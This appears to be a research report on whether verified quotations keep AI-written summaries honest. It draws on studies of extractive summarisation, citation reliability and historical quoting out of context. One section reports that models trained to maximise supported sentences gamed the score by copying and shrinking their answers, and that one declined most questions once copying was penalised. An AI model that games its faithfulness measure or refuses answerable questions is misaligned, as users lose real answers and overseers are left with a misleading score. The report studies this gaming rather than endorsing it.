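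An article about Mount Everest shows how the problems arise. It opens by saying that most climbers who try to reach the summit fail, then continues, "But they do leave their trash. Thousands of pounds of it." The next sentence begins "That's why" and reports that an Indian army team plans to collect at least 4,000 kilograms of waste. The article later mentions that more than 200 climbers have died attempting the peak and that other groups have tried to clean it up before.

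| Problem | Share of summaries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coreference: a word like "this" or "he" has nothing clear to refer to | 15.4% | The summary opens with "That's why", and the reader never learns the reason |
| Incomplete discourse: a connecting word like "but" has lost what it connects to | 10.7% | The summary opens with "But they do leave their trash" |
| Other misleading information | 4.9% | In a different article, about a steak-eating contest, the wrong people seem to have won |
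| Incorrect coreference: the word now refers to something else | 3.9% | "That's why" follows the sentence about failed climbs, so the army seems to be going because climbers fail |
| Incorrect discourse: pieces seem to connect in a way they don't in the source | 1.1% | "More than 200 climbers have died" runs straight into "to clean up the trash" |

The rates add up to more than 30.3% because some summaries had several problems.

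Cao and colleagues' 30% for freely written summaries covers only those with content that the source doesn't support, so it isn't comparable with this 30.3%. In the extractive summaries, only the two "incorrect" categories count as unsupported content, and they affect at most 81 of the 1,600 summaries, or about 5%. The 30.3% is better compared with FRANK's 42%, since both include muddled references and connections, although Zhang and colleagues also counted misleading selection. On these figures, copying cut unsupported content from roughly 30% of summaries to 5%, and problems of all kinds from 42% to 30%. The comparison is rough because different people judged different articles, but it suggests that copying greatly reduces unsupported content and modestly reduces problems overall.

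Some of the remaining problems are more dangerous than others. A reader who sees a summary open with "That's why" can usually tell that something is missing and go to the article. But nothing warns the reader that climbers' failures aren't the reason the army is going up Everest. At most one summary in ten had a less visible fault like this, counting the two "incorrect" categories and the misleading summaries together. That is probably a better estimate of the danger to a trusting reader than 30.3%, although readers can also miss an incomplete reference if they fill the gap with a wrong guess.

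The 4.9% rate matters most for this report's question, because those summaries mislead in ways that broken references and connections don't explain. It is also the least certain of the five rates. The annotators discussed their disagreements about references and connections until they agreed, but each kept their own view on whether a summary was misleading. Zhang and colleagues counted a summary only if both of its annotators called it misleading, even if for different reasons. Counting summaries that at least one annotator called misleading would raise the rate to 9.3%. None of the 16 systems had an incentive to slant its summaries, so both rates cover only accidental misleading.

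Extraction may also work better or worse on news articles than on other documents. In a quick test, Zhang and colleagues looked at 23 extractive summaries of medical papers and found nine faults in references or connections, seven of them in references. This shows that the problem isn't limited to news, but the sample is too small to estimate a rate.

### Why the best sentences made the worst summaries

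The system with the fewest problems copied the first three sentences of each article. Consecutive sentences keep their connections to each other, and the opening sentences have nothing earlier to refer back to. The summaries only occasionally needed a fourth sentence to complete the thought.

Two systems called *oracles* had the most problems. An oracle is given the human-written summary, which an ordinary system wouldn't have, and picks the passages from the article that share the most wording with it. Researchers use oracles to estimate the best score an extractive system could reach. The passages they picked often came from the middle of an article, where sentences depend more on what precedes them. One oracle, which could also copy parts of sentences, had more than 100 problems in its 100 summaries. It produced the most incorrect connections, including the one that made it seem that 200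 people were killed in a clean-up.

So the systems that picked the most relevant passages also represented them least reliably. ROUGE, the standard score for summaries, measures how much their wording overlaps with a human-written summary, not whether each passage makes sense without the surrounding text. Histruct+, the newest system in the study (2022), still made many of these errors.

Copying the opening suits news because reporters put the main points first, but it isn't a general solution. The first three sentences of a forty-sentence test report might give only the purpose of the test, the name of the model and the date.

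The test report from earlier shows how a sensible scoring rule can go wrong. Suppose a system scores each sentence separately and has room for two. It gives 0.9 to the recommendation against release "until this is fixed", 0.7 to the sentence about passing 18 of 20 tests and 0.5 to the sentence about deleted files. It will keep the first two and drop the third, the only one that explains what "this" means. The summary could have included that explanation by leaving out the test count. In *Relevant but Incomplete* (2026), Hu, Li and colleagues prove more generally that when a system adds up separate scores, nothing in the total rewards keeping a sentence together with the one it depends on.

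Their own measurements are among the closest recent equivalents to those of Zhang and colleagues, but the reader is a language model instead of a person. They tested programs that save computation by shortening a text before a language model reads it. In one example, one program kept a sentence that mentions a man named Tim DuBois and another that places Southwest City in McDonald County. It deleted the sentence saying that DuBois was born in Southwest City, so the model could no longer work out his county of birth.

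When set to keep 30% of the text, all six programs made this kind of error, at rates of 32% to 60% on questions that required combining two facts. In a separate test on 80 long documents, every shortened document still mentioned at least one thing whose first mention had been cut. Using a stronger model to read the shortened texts didn't make up for the loss. On one set of questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 8.8 percentage points less accurate with them than with texts that kept both necessary paragraphs.

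Those rates probably overstate the problem for a current model that reads a whole document and picks its own quotations, since it can detect when a word like "this" needs an explanation. The fault is also fairly easy to reduce. Hu and colleagues trained a small model to find omitted sentences that the remaining text depends on and restore the most important ones. On one set of questions, this raised accuracy by 4.7 points and increased the share of text kept from 30% to only 31%. Unlike restoring an antecedent, deciding whether a selection gives a fair picture of a document is not a well-defined task.

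### What automatic scores miss

If a program could spot the bad extracts, people would only have to read those. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the annotators' judgements with five automatic scores that researchers already used for summaries. Four of the scores had correlations between −0.04 and 0.17 with the total number of problems, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. BERTScore had the highest correlation, at 0.37.

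The poor results make sense given how the scores work. FactCC, for example, estimates whether the source supports each sentence of a summary. This works well for catching invented facts, but a copied sentence passes almost automatically, even if the summary omits the surrounding text needed to understand it. Such faithfulness scores can therefore make extractive systems look nearly perfect.

Zhang and colleagues built a replacement called EXTEVAL, which adds up the results of four checks. The first three look for words such as "he" or "that" that refer to different things in the summary and the article, references whose first mention is missing, and connecting words that have lost a neighbouring sentence. The fourth compares the average emotional tone of the summary with that of the article. EXTEVAL's correlation with the total was 0.54, well above that of any older score.

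Nearly all of that improvement came from references and connections. For the summaries that annotators called misleading for other reasons, EXTEVAL's correlation was 0.04. The tone check by itself reached 0.14. It could catch a cheerful summary of a grim article, but not the manager's one-sentence summary, "The model passed 18 of 20 tests", because that summary is as flat in tone as the report it comes from.

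Even on incorrect references, one of its strengths, the program found only 28 of the around 60 that annotators had identified, and it wrongly flagged another 4. The researchers then wrote a second program to replace each unclear word with the name or phrase it stood for, and it repaired 16 of the 28 correctly. A repaired sentence no longer matches the source character for character, so a system that insists on verified quotations would have to mark the insertion, as editors do with square brackets.

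### What quotation saves and costs the reader

Worledge and colleagues measured how well summaries serve someone with limited time and a question to answer, which studies of errors leave out. They took 480 questions, from ordinary Google searches to requests for medical advice, and produced five kinds of answer to each, ranging from quotations alone to freely written prose.

| Kind of answer | What the system may do with the source | Average words |
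|---|---|---|
| Extractive | List passages of about 1,000 characters | 236 |
| Quoted | Join short word-for-word quotations with a few words of its own | 57 |
| Paraphrased | Reword the quotations but keep all their information | 60 |
| Entailed | Reword, drop details and draw conclusions that follow from the quotations | 33 |
| Abstractive | Do all of this and add information without a citation | 38 |

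GPT-4 first wrote the quoted answer, then rewrote it in three freer styles. All four versions started from the same evidence, so differences between them should mostly reflect the wording. Thirty-one paid raters then judged how useful and fluent the answers were, whether the citations supported them, and how long it took to check a sentence.

Paraphrasing a quotation made a sentence more than 40% slower to check. Paraphrased answers were only three words longer on average, so most of the extra time probably went on checking the rewording. But the researchers timed individual sentences, and entailed answers were a little over half as long as quoted ones, so free wording might slow down someone checking a whole answer less than these figures suggest.

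The citations were very reliable. Worledge and colleagues confirmed that 3 of 1,383 citations from quoted answers supported nothing in the sentence they were attached to, against 23 of 998 from entailed ones. All three failures in quoted answers were quotations taken out of context. In one, a user asked about the right to property under the Indian constitution, and the system replied, "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right". The quotation came from an exam-practice page, where it was one of two statements that students had to judge true or false. The statement is correct, but the page hadn't asserted it, and the system could just as easily have quoted a false one.

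The 0.2% failure rate and the 30.3% rate in the study of extractive summaries measure different things. Worledge's raters checked whether each citation's source supported at least one claim in the sentence. A summary of the test report that quoted only the 18 passes would receive a perfect score. The low rate is good evidence that a quoted sentence usually means what it seems to mean, but not that the answer as a whole is representative.

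The quoted answers also had a fault that the citation check wasn't designed to find. When asked who plays Jack's mother in the sitcom *30 Rock*, GPT-4 quoted a sentence that begins "From 2007 to 2012, she had a recurring role" and never named the actress. Worledge and colleagues class this as an unhelpful answer. It is also an incomplete coreference, a fault Zhang and colleagues found in much older systems.

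Quoted answers fell furthest behind freely written ones on usefulness, and better copying would not have fixed the causes. One question asked whether two films had directors from the same country. The quoted answer gave four sentences about the films and their directors, from which the reader could infer that one director was Argentine and the other British, but it did not include the answer, "no". About half of the poorly rated quoted answers to questions that required combining facts gave the premises without the conclusion. When users wanted an explanation fit for an eight-year-old, the system quoted sources that used words such as "bicameral" and "synodical". When someone with diabetes asked how often to check their blood sugar, the system produced nine quotations, several of them about how to use the needle and the test strip.

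When the quoted answer got less than the top rating for usefulness, the entailed version got the top rating 89.6% of the time. But raters judged only how useful an answer seemed, and often had no way of knowing whether it was right. This is a serious limitation, because the 2024 version of Google's Gemini, which was also tested, scored about as well for usefulness as the freer kinds of answer, even though its citations fully supported only 15.0% of its sentences.

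The entailed answers suggest that a system can keep much of the benefit of quotation without being limited to quotations if it chooses its passages before writing. The system did this for all five kinds of answer, and as a result 95% to 100% of the citations supported something in the sentence they were attached to. When GPT-4 answered from memory and another program looked for sources afterwards, the citations fully supported only 43.4% of sentences. Even when the system chose its passages first, free wording produced more citation errors than quotation did.

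In a survey of 200 people accompanying the experiment, users preferred search engines to uncited chatbots for high-stakes questions, mainly because they could see where the information came from. Worledge and colleagues recommend quotation for work such as legal research, where an expert reader will draw the conclusions. For clinical notes or explanations of medical records, they recommend paraphrased or entailed text with expert checking, because the raw wording would be little use to the reader. A manager deciding whether to release a model needs both a paraphrased conclusion they can act on and the testers' own words for the parts the decision depends on.

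### What copying shows about the model

A model can score high on faithfulness because it understands its sources or because it copies them. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Copying Is Not Grounding* by examining answers that models wrote from supplied passages. They counted a sentence as copied if at least half of its words were in runs of five or more that exactly matched the passages, and as the model's own otherwise.

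In one collection, human labelers found 12.2% of the models' own sentences unsupported, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones. Automatic checks on four sets of questions showed a similar pattern, with the models' own sentences unsupported 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as the copied ones. This is strong evidence that copying prevents errors. The remaining 1.9% may be partly due to the loose definition of "copied", which allows up to half of a sentence to be new. A system that verified whole quotations would presumably do better.

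Because of this gap, a model can raise its overall score by copying more sentences, even if the source supports no more of the sentences it writes itself. If *a* is the share of the model's own sentences that the source supports, *c* is the same share for copied sentences, and *p* is the proportion of sentences that are copied, the overall score is *a* + *p*(*c* − *a*). With the human labels, *a* is 87.8% and *c* is 98.1%, so a model that writes everything itself scores 87.8%, and one that copies half its sentences scores about 93%.

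Models learn to copy more and say less when training rewards them for supported sentences. Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to maximise the share of its sentences that were supported. Its score on one set of questions rose from 87.1% to 98.9%. Meanwhile, the share of copied words rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. Its responses contained 27.6% of the correct short answers, down from 45.5%. When the researchers then penalised copying, the model declined 64.5% of the questions, and two thirds of its sentences only restated what the user had asked.

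It worked better to give the model credit only for supported sentences that it had written itself and that helped answer the question. Across four models and five sets of questions, this method typically cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by 38% and raised the number of supported ones by 46%. Human annotators confirmed a smaller improvement for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%. All the models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

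Quotation still makes sense where the reader wants the source's words, and Pham and colleagues accept that ordinary faithfulness training already produces verbatim text for such uses. But a copied sentence doesn't show whether the model would describe the source correctly in its own words, which matters when summaries combine quotations with connecting text. At the error rates above, a system that copied 80% of its sentences would score 96% overall, even though about one in eight of the sentences it wrote itself would be unsupported. Anyone publishing an error rate for such a system should report the unquoted sentences separately.

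## What does the history of quoting out of context show?

The summarising systems in those studies had nothing to gain from slanting what they copied, but people who quote each other often do. People were misleading readers with genuine words from public sources long before AI. We can't use the record of misleading quotations to estimate how often quotation misleads, because collectors keep only the examples that somebody noticed. But the record does show how people create a false impression from genuine words, and which of their methods would be stopped by a program that matches quotations to their sources.

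Attempts to discredit Judaism by quoting rabbinic texts go back at least to the twelfth century. In Germany between the wars, Julius Streicher, editor of the antisemitic weekly *Der Stürmer*, regularly printed passages from the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, in shortened form that seemed to recommend greed, slavery and ritual murder. The American writer Milton Mayer called this *contextomy*, from the surgical suffix *-tomy*, meaning cutting. World Wide Words, a site about English vocabulary, dates the word to 1966, but Fallacy Files, a site about errors of reasoning, reports an unsuccessful search for where Mayer used it.

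Streicher's articles are an imperfect test of verified quotation because people who quote the Talmud against Jews often mistranslate passages as well as truncating them, and some have invented passages. A program that compared the quotations with a trusted edition would catch the inventions and perhaps some of the mistranslations, but it would accept the truncated passages.

*Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* (2023) cites content analyses in which deceptive news articles contained more direct quotations than trustworthy ones, so heavy quotation is not a sign of honesty.

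### Film advertisements

Advertising makes a cleaner test, because anyone can compare the advertisement with the review.

| Title | Advertisement | What the critic wrote | Exact match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Se7en* (1995) | "a small masterpiece" | The opening credits are "a small masterpiece of dementia"; the film gets a B− | Yes |
| *Hoodlum* (1997) | "irresistible" | Laurence Fishburne's character is "irresistible even", but "even this actor can only do so much" | Yes |
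| *Live Free or Die Hard* (2007) | "hysterically... entertaining" | "hysterically overproduced and surprisingly entertaining" | Only in pieces |
| *Lost* (television series) | "the most addictively awesome television show of all time" | "the most confusing, asinine, ridiculous—yet somehow addictively awesome" show | Only in pieces |

In the first two advertisements, the cut changes what the praise applies to. Owen Gleiberman of *Entertainment Weekly* was praising the credit sequence of *Se7en*, but the shortened quotation seems to describe the whole film. Kenneth Turan's review of *Hoodlum* in the *Los Angeles Times* praised Fishburne's performance but said that even it couldn't ignite the film. The *Live Free or Die Hard* advertisement moves an adverb from "overproduced" to "entertaining", and the one for *Lost* removes the insults.

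A program that accepts only unbroken strings would reject the last two advertisements and pass the first two. A minimum length, like the one in GopherCite's training, would stop a one-word quotation, but any minimum that excluded "a small masterpiece" would also exclude many fair quotations. Requiring whole sentences would work better, since Gleiberman's full sentence is plainly about the credits, though it would still leave out the B−.

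### Views the author rejects

Quoting a whole sentence can still mislead when the writer is stating an opposing view in order to answer it. In *On the Origin of Species*, Charles Darwin wrote that the idea that natural selection formed the eye "seems, I freely confess, absurd". Creationists have often quoted this confession without the sentence that follows. That sentence, quoted in Wikipedia (2008), begins "Yet reason tells me". In it, Darwin argues that if many grades of eye exist between the simple and the complex, each useful to its owner, and if eyes vary and the variations are inherited, then the difficulty "can hardly be considered real".

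Opponents of religion quote John Adams, the second US president, as saying that no world could be better than this one "if there were no religion in it". Adams was rejecting that view, and he put it in quotation marks in his letter. As Fallacy Files' *Familiar Contextomies* documents, he wrote that he had been on the point of saying this twenty times while reading, but that it would have been fanatical, and that a world without religion would be hell.

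A quotation from the Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes is a less clear-cut example. Critics quote him as defining truth as "the majority vote of that nation that could lick all others". In the original 1918 article, Holmes introduces the line as something he used to say when he was young. But he goes on to call it correct in one respect, saying that people do test truth by a present or imagined future majority. The full passage expresses a more careful opinion than the crude one quoted, though a critic might still dislike it.

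The philosopher Macagno analyses manipulated quotation in terms of *commitment*, meaning what a speaker has accepted in a discussion and can fairly be held to. Darwin wrote the sentence that creationists quote, but he was not committed to the conclusion they draw from it. A string match can confirm that the sentence is in his book, but not what he was committed to.

### Sentences that stop too soon

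Another method is to end the quotation just before a qualification. In evidence to a House of Commons inquiry into homeopathy, the British Homeopathic Association quoted a research paper as finding "some evidence that homeopathic treatments are more effective than placebo". The paper immediately went on to say that this evidence was weak because the trials were poor, and that the better trials were more likely to find no benefit.

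In its 2010 report, the committee concluded that homeopathy performs no better than placebo and criticised its advocates for treating the evidence selectively. The committee's members had time, expert witnesses and submissions from opponents, but the reader of a single summary may have none of these.

A quotation can also drop one half of a contrast. Bill Maher's documentary *Religulous* (2008) attributes this line to Thomas Jefferson on screen: "Christianity is the most perverted system that ever shone on man." According to Fallacy Files, Jefferson had called it "the most sublime & benevolent, but most perverted system". He was attacking people who profited from mystery and feared anyone who would simplify the Christian philosophy. A strict program would reject the film's version because its first words are not Jefferson's, but it would accept "most perverted system that ever shone on man".

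Sometimes the lost words are at the end. In 2010 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said Congress had to pass the health care bill for people to learn what it contained, "away from the fog of the controversy". The Present Age, a newsletter, complains that millions of people still take the remark as an admission that members of Congress hadn't read the bill. The last seven words suggest she meant that the public would understand the law better once the argument was over.

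People who know the whole passage may still disagree about whether a cut was unfair. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider said that each researcher must decide "what the right balance is between being effective, and being honest". His next sentence was "I hope that means being both." In *Selective Quotation is Alive and Well*, a writer for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, admits leaving out the second sentence. The writer calls the omission unfair to Schneider but says it didn't materially change his point. Schneider's defenders would say it changed the point completely. A program for detecting missing context would need a standard for such cases, and people don't agree on one.

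Corrections can go wrong in the same way, as happened with a letter by Abraham Lincoln. In a 2000 book, Lerone Bennett Jr. wrote that Lincoln did not openly oppose the anti-immigrant Know-Nothing Party because, in Lincoln's words, "they are mostly my old political and personal friends". The historian James McPherson, reviewing the book for *The New York Times*, accused Bennett of distortion by omission. According to a common retelling, Bennett left out the part where Lincoln breaks with these friends and anticipates the "painful necessity of my taking an open stand against them".

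The letter, which Lincoln sent to the abolitionist Owen Lovejoy in August 1855, supports neither version fully. Lincoln wrote that he had hoped the party would die out *without* that painful necessity. The retelling that corrects Bennett quotes Lincoln's words exactly but starts one word too late, leaving out "without". Bennett was therefore right that Lincoln was keeping quiet, but he left out that Lincoln thought the party's principles little better than those of people who wanted to extend slavery.

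### Quotations strung together

Joining genuine fragments can produce a speech that nobody gave. *Trashing the Planet*, a 1990 book by Dixy Lee Ray and Lou Guzzo, quotes Ben Bradlee, editor of *The Washington Post*, as telling a symposium, "To hell with the news! I'm no longer interested in news," and, a few words later, "We don't print the truth." Fallacy Files traces the first part to a report by the press critic Reed Irvine. According to Irvine, Bradlee had no problem with two fellow panellists who favoured advocacy, but warned that "as soon as you say" something like "To hell with the news!", a "kooky constituency" comes after you. The remark about truth came from a different occasion.

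A program that required the whole quotation to come from one document would catch the splice but not the problem with the first half, where Bradlee is imitating someone else. The full account doesn't entirely clear him either, since he warned about the consequences of expressing the view but did not object to the view itself.

In a 1973 essay, the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky wrote that creationists' favourite sport was "stringing together quotations, carefully and sometimes expertly taken out of context". The aim was to suggest that evolutionary biologists agree on nothing, and some of his colleagues were amazed to find themselves quoted as opponents of evolution.

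Quotations can mislead even when each one keeps its original meaning. Biologists argue about how fast evolution happens and which mechanisms matter most. Ten accurate quotations from those arguments, with nothing about what the same biologists agree on, would make the whole theory look shaky because the selection would not be representative.

### Is a link to the source enough?

Nearly all of these sources were public, so a summary could link each quotation to the full passage. Links may not be enough to stop quotations from misleading, but they help. Every correction above depended on someone having the exact words and knowing where to look for them, which a paraphrase would have made harder.

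The most direct evidence against relying on links comes from Matthew McGlone, a communication researcher. In *Quoted Out of Context* (2005), he reported that the false impression left by a misleading excerpt can linger even after people see the quotation in its original context. This is a more serious problem than readers not clicking, because it can affect even those who see the context. But nobody seems to have repeated the work directly, so it is weak evidence on its own.

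Research on corrections gives some support to the idea that false information keeps affecting people's judgements after they learn it is false, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. In an online experiment with 1,841 people during the UK's 2017 general election, a fact check reduced belief in a claim about EU immigration and the health service, but the reduction had disappeared by the follow-up survey. The evidence is mixed on impressions of people, which are closest to what a misleading quotation damages. One set of four experiments found that retracted claims about a person had no lasting influence.

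Those experiments also differ from contextomy because a retraction withdraws a claim, whereas someone who reads the full passage learns that the speaker did use the quoted words. It seems plausible that this makes the first impression harder to drop, but that is a guess.

Evidence also suggests that readers respond to context when they can see it. In *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* (2026), 29 people judged whether words were positive, negative, both or neither, first in isolation and later in a passage. They changed their judgement in 56.8% of pairs, compared with 19.9% when the passage was written to preserve the isolated reading. Judging a word's tone is very different from judging a politician, and nobody had tried to mislead these readers. The result still suggests printing the surrounding sentences beside a quotation instead of leaving them behind a link.

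Context added later may not reach the people who saw the excerpt. Shortly before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Vice President Dick Cheney said of Saddam Hussein in an interview that "we believe he has, in fact, reconstituted nuclear weapons". Cheney had been talking about Saddam's attempts to build such weapons, and he later said that he had misspoken. Fallacy Files traces the misleading version to an article published the day after the interview. Cheney's office soon had a correction added to a reprint of the quotation, but critics of the war kept repeating the quotation. A string match would have passed it each time, because Cheney did say those words.

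### Citing only the studies that agree

A link to the full passage can't help when the missing evidence is in another document. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced how evidence went missing in this way in research on inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers believed that patients' muscles produce β amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the muscles. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the idea and mapped the 675 citations they used to support or question it.

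Ten of the papers contained the data that mattered most. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the belief, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers. In the neglected papers, three independent laboratories examined 35 patients between them and found no affected muscle fibres in 28. The other seven patients had five or fewer, in samples that typically contain thousands of fibres.

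Researchers didn't cite the six critical papers, and nobody published an argument against them. Rivalry doesn't explain this, because two of the six came from the same laboratory as the four supportive papers. That laboratory's researchers never cited one of those two again, although they cited other original data on the protein 104 times.

Review articles spread the imbalance. Greenberg counted *citation paths*, the chains of citations that lead from one paper to another, and found that 63% ran through a single review. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supporting paths grew 777-fold to about 220,000, while the critical view had 28. A researcher who followed the references back from a recent paper would almost always have arrived at the supportive data.

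Checking quotations would have caught some of the faults. Researchers used 37 citations to support the claim that the protein appears before other damage, but nine were to papers with no statement about the timing. A system that required a supporting quotation from each cited paper would have found nothing to quote in those nine. Other papers had turned a hypothesis into a fact, or cited a study as confirmation when it found no precursor of the protein in three of five patients and only a "few fibres" with it in the other two. Anyone who opened those sources could have spotted these faults.

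Neither check would have removed the main bias. The four supportive papers did report supportive results, so a summary could have quoted them accurately and linked to every page without giving readers any reason to suspect that six other papers existed.

Greenberg then simulated the literature without the bias, adding citations to equivalent critical papers wherever a paper had supported the belief. In the original network, a standard method for ranking web pages by their links had identified only supportive papers as authorities. In the simulation, five of the six neglected papers became authorities too. This suggests that they were obscure because of the pattern of citation rather than because they came too late or addressed a side issue. Greenberg did not test whether the belief was false. He also had to interpret what each citation meant, and a colleague checked his extraction of the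 text and citations for only 17% of the papers.

At least two other fields have similar problems. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* mapped the citations of 51 follow-up studies of surgery to remove tumours that have spread from the bowel to the lungs. It found that a paper questioning the operation had been cited twice, while supporters cited one another heavily. The authors called this a "feeding frenzy", which suggests that they had taken a side. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced common figures about food and water through citation networks of 764 and 2,926 documents. The researchers looked for chains that ended in a document that gave no source for the figure or didn't contain it.

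Much of this may have been unintentional. Greenberg suggests that many authors never heard of the critical data because no review mentioned it, and so had little to say about it. But he also obtained nine successful grant applications on the subject, and eight of them contained biased citation or invented support. The applicants had money to gain from making the belief look secure, whether or not they knew they were slanting the evidence. An AI system could reproduce the bias without any motive of its own by quoting the most cited papers in such a literature.

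### Changed words, same meaning

An inexact quotation can be fair, and *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* involved both fair and unfair ones. The journalist Janet Malcolm recorded more than 40 hours of interviews with the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson. Masson sued over passages she printed in quotation marks, and the U.S. Supreme Court compared six of them with the tapes.

One passage concerned why Masson took an old family name, Moussaieff, as his middle name. Malcolm quoted him as saying that "it sounded better", while on the tape he said that he "just liked it". The Court found the difference immaterial. In another passage, Malcolm quoted Masson as saying of a rude remark about psychoanalysis in one of his lectures, "I don't know why I put it in." On the tape, he told Malcolm that the remark was true and that he really believed it. The Court ruled this difference material, because the printed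 version made a remark he believed seem like a whim.

In a third passage, the damage came from a deletion. Masson was describing how Kurt Eissler, the head of the archives, had urged him to keep quiet about his dismissal. In Malcolm's version, Eissler says that silence is "the honorable thing to do", and Masson comments that "he had the wrong man". On the tape, Masson makes that comment after saying that Eissler also told him he would save face and might get his job back in a few years. The deletion made Masson seem to be rejecting an appeal to honour when he was rejecting a bargain. The Court held that a jury could find this defamatory. A matching program would have rejected the harmless change about the name. If Malcolm had marked this deletion with an ellipsis, a program that checks each piece separately would have accepted it.

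Under the test the Court borrowed from a legal textbook, an inaccurate statement counts as false only if it "would have a different effect on the mind of the reader" than the truth. A summary's reader needs to know something similar, but applying the test takes judgement. Justice Byron White objected partly for this reason. He argued that a reporter who knowingly puts unspoken words in quotation marks has already told a falsehood, and that the majority was letting reporters "lie a little, but not too much". He pointed out that a writer who is unsure of the exact words can report the substance without quotation marks.

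White's position is a good argument for strict matching. Checking whether the words are the same is simpler than checking whether the meaning is, and an AI system that can't reproduce a passage exactly can paraphrase it openly. But his rule would not have given Masson a remedy for an exact quotation cut in a misleading place. The majority's rule let Masson's case go to trial, but he lost. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the jury in the second of two trials found that some of the quotations were false and one was defamatory, but that Malcolm had not been reckless enough for libel.

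A federal appeals court later applied the majority's test to a quotation with no altered words. As LexPlug's *Price v. Stossel* explains, a television programme broadcast a clip in which the preacher Frederick Price seemed to boast about his possessions. In the sermon, he was speaking as an imaginary character. A lower court had compared the clip with Price's actual wealth and found it substantially true. The appeals court held that the clip's meaning should instead be compared with the sermon's, so a broadcast of Price's exact words could count as a false statement.

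## Why can genuine evidence, selectively shown, lead a careful reader wrong?

Checking each quotation more carefully would catch many of the historical distortions, but not the one-sided citing in the muscle disease research, because the supportive findings cited there were genuine.

A program that checks quotations one at a time approves a summary if every quotation in it passes. If someone deletes a few quotations, the rest still pass, so a program that approves a fair set of passages must also approve every smaller set taken from it, including the most slanted one. For example, if it approves all three sentences of the test report, it must also approve "The model passed 18 of 20 tests" by itself.

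Checking each quotation more strictly doesn't change this. A program could confirm that the quoted sentence keeps its original meaning, is attributed to the right speaker and supports the claim beside it. It would still approve the one-sentence summary, because nothing is wrong with the sentence itself.

A check that accepts the full report but rejects the single sentence has to use information beyond the quotations shown. A matching program already has the whole source, so it could compare the quotations with the passages left out. The hard part is setting a standard for which omissions matter to this reader. Another option is to control how the passages are chosen. Drawing them at random, for instance, would prevent slanted selection, but it is a poor way to summarise most documents.

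### The same quotations under two selection rules

Suppose a source contains 20 statements about a product. Each statement has a 70% chance of being favourable if the product is good and a 30% chance if it is bad. The reader initially thinks good and bad are equally likely, then sees a summary with five verified quotations, all favourable.

Five favourable quotations are strong evidence that a product is good if a program drew them at random. A good product would yield five favourable quotations 16.8% of the time (0.7⁵), and a bad one 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). The result is about 69 times as likely if the product is good, so a reader who started with even odds can be 98.6% confident that it is.

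Now suppose the summariser looks for favourable statements and shows five whenever the source has at least five. A good product almost always has that many, but a bad one also does 76% of the time. The odds that the product is good are only about 1.3 to 1, so the reader should be 57% confident that it is. The quotations are word for word the same, so the reader can't tell from them which rule the summariser used.

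A reader who wrongly assumes that the quotations were chosen at random can be badly misled. With random selection, a bad product gets five favourable quotations in about one summary out of 400. A summariser that looks for favourable quotations finds five for a bad product in three summaries out of four, and each time the reader ends up 98.6% sure that the product is good.

The length of the source matters a great deal, because a longer one gives the summariser more to choose from.

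| Statements in the source | Chance that a bad product has at least five favourable ones | Confidence justified by five selected favourable quotations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24% | 98.6% |
| 10 | 15% | 86% |
| 20 | 76% | 57% |
| 50 | 99.98% | 50% |

When the source has 50 statements, the reader learns essentially nothing from the five quotations. This is a problem because people most want summaries of long documents. Asking for more quotations helps only if they make up a large share of the source. Ten selected favourable quotations justify 95% confidence when the source has 20 statements, but only 51% when it has 50.

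Even a little doubt about the selection rule should greatly reduce a reader's confidence in the product. A reader who is 90% sure that the selection was random, and otherwise suspects the favourable-first rule, should be 76% confident in the product. A summary containing only praise is a reason to suspect slant, because random selection seldom produces five favourable quotations out of five, even for a good product, whereas a slanted summariser nearly always does.

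A summary can include some criticism and still mislead. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, models a presenter who can't forge observations but can drop them. The presenter does best by dropping just enough for the rest to look like the complete data from a better case. In the example, a typical bad product has six favourable statements and fourteen unfavourable ones. A summariser could quote all six favourable statements and two of the unfavourable ones. The quotations would then be 75% favourable, about the same as for a good product, and the summary would look balanced.

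Unlike in this example, the statements in real documents aren't independent, and one sentence about deleted files can outweigh a dozen about passed tests. The percentages therefore illustrate how much the selection rule can matter, but they aren't an estimate for any actual summary.

### Why silence might give the game away

A serious objection from economics is that readers can treat whatever a summary leaves out as bad news. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) argued that even a seller without competitors will reveal everything to buyers who reason this way.

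Imagine a seller with a closed box that can hold 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can't lie about it, because anyone can count them after the sale. If every number is equally likely, suppose buyers assume that an unlabelled box holds the average, about 50. Sellers with more than 50 will then label their boxes to get a better price. The remaining unlabelled boxes hold about 25 on average, so sellers with more than 25 label theirs too. The average keeps falling until only an empty box goes unlabelled. Economists call this *unravelling*.

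Vague labels fail for the same reason. If the seller promises "at least six" apples on the label, buyers can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. Buyers assume the worst that the seller's words allow, so the seller might as well give the exact number.

Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who has many pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. In the equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing strategy, the buyer suspects that anything withheld is unfavourable, and the salesman conceals nothing that matters.

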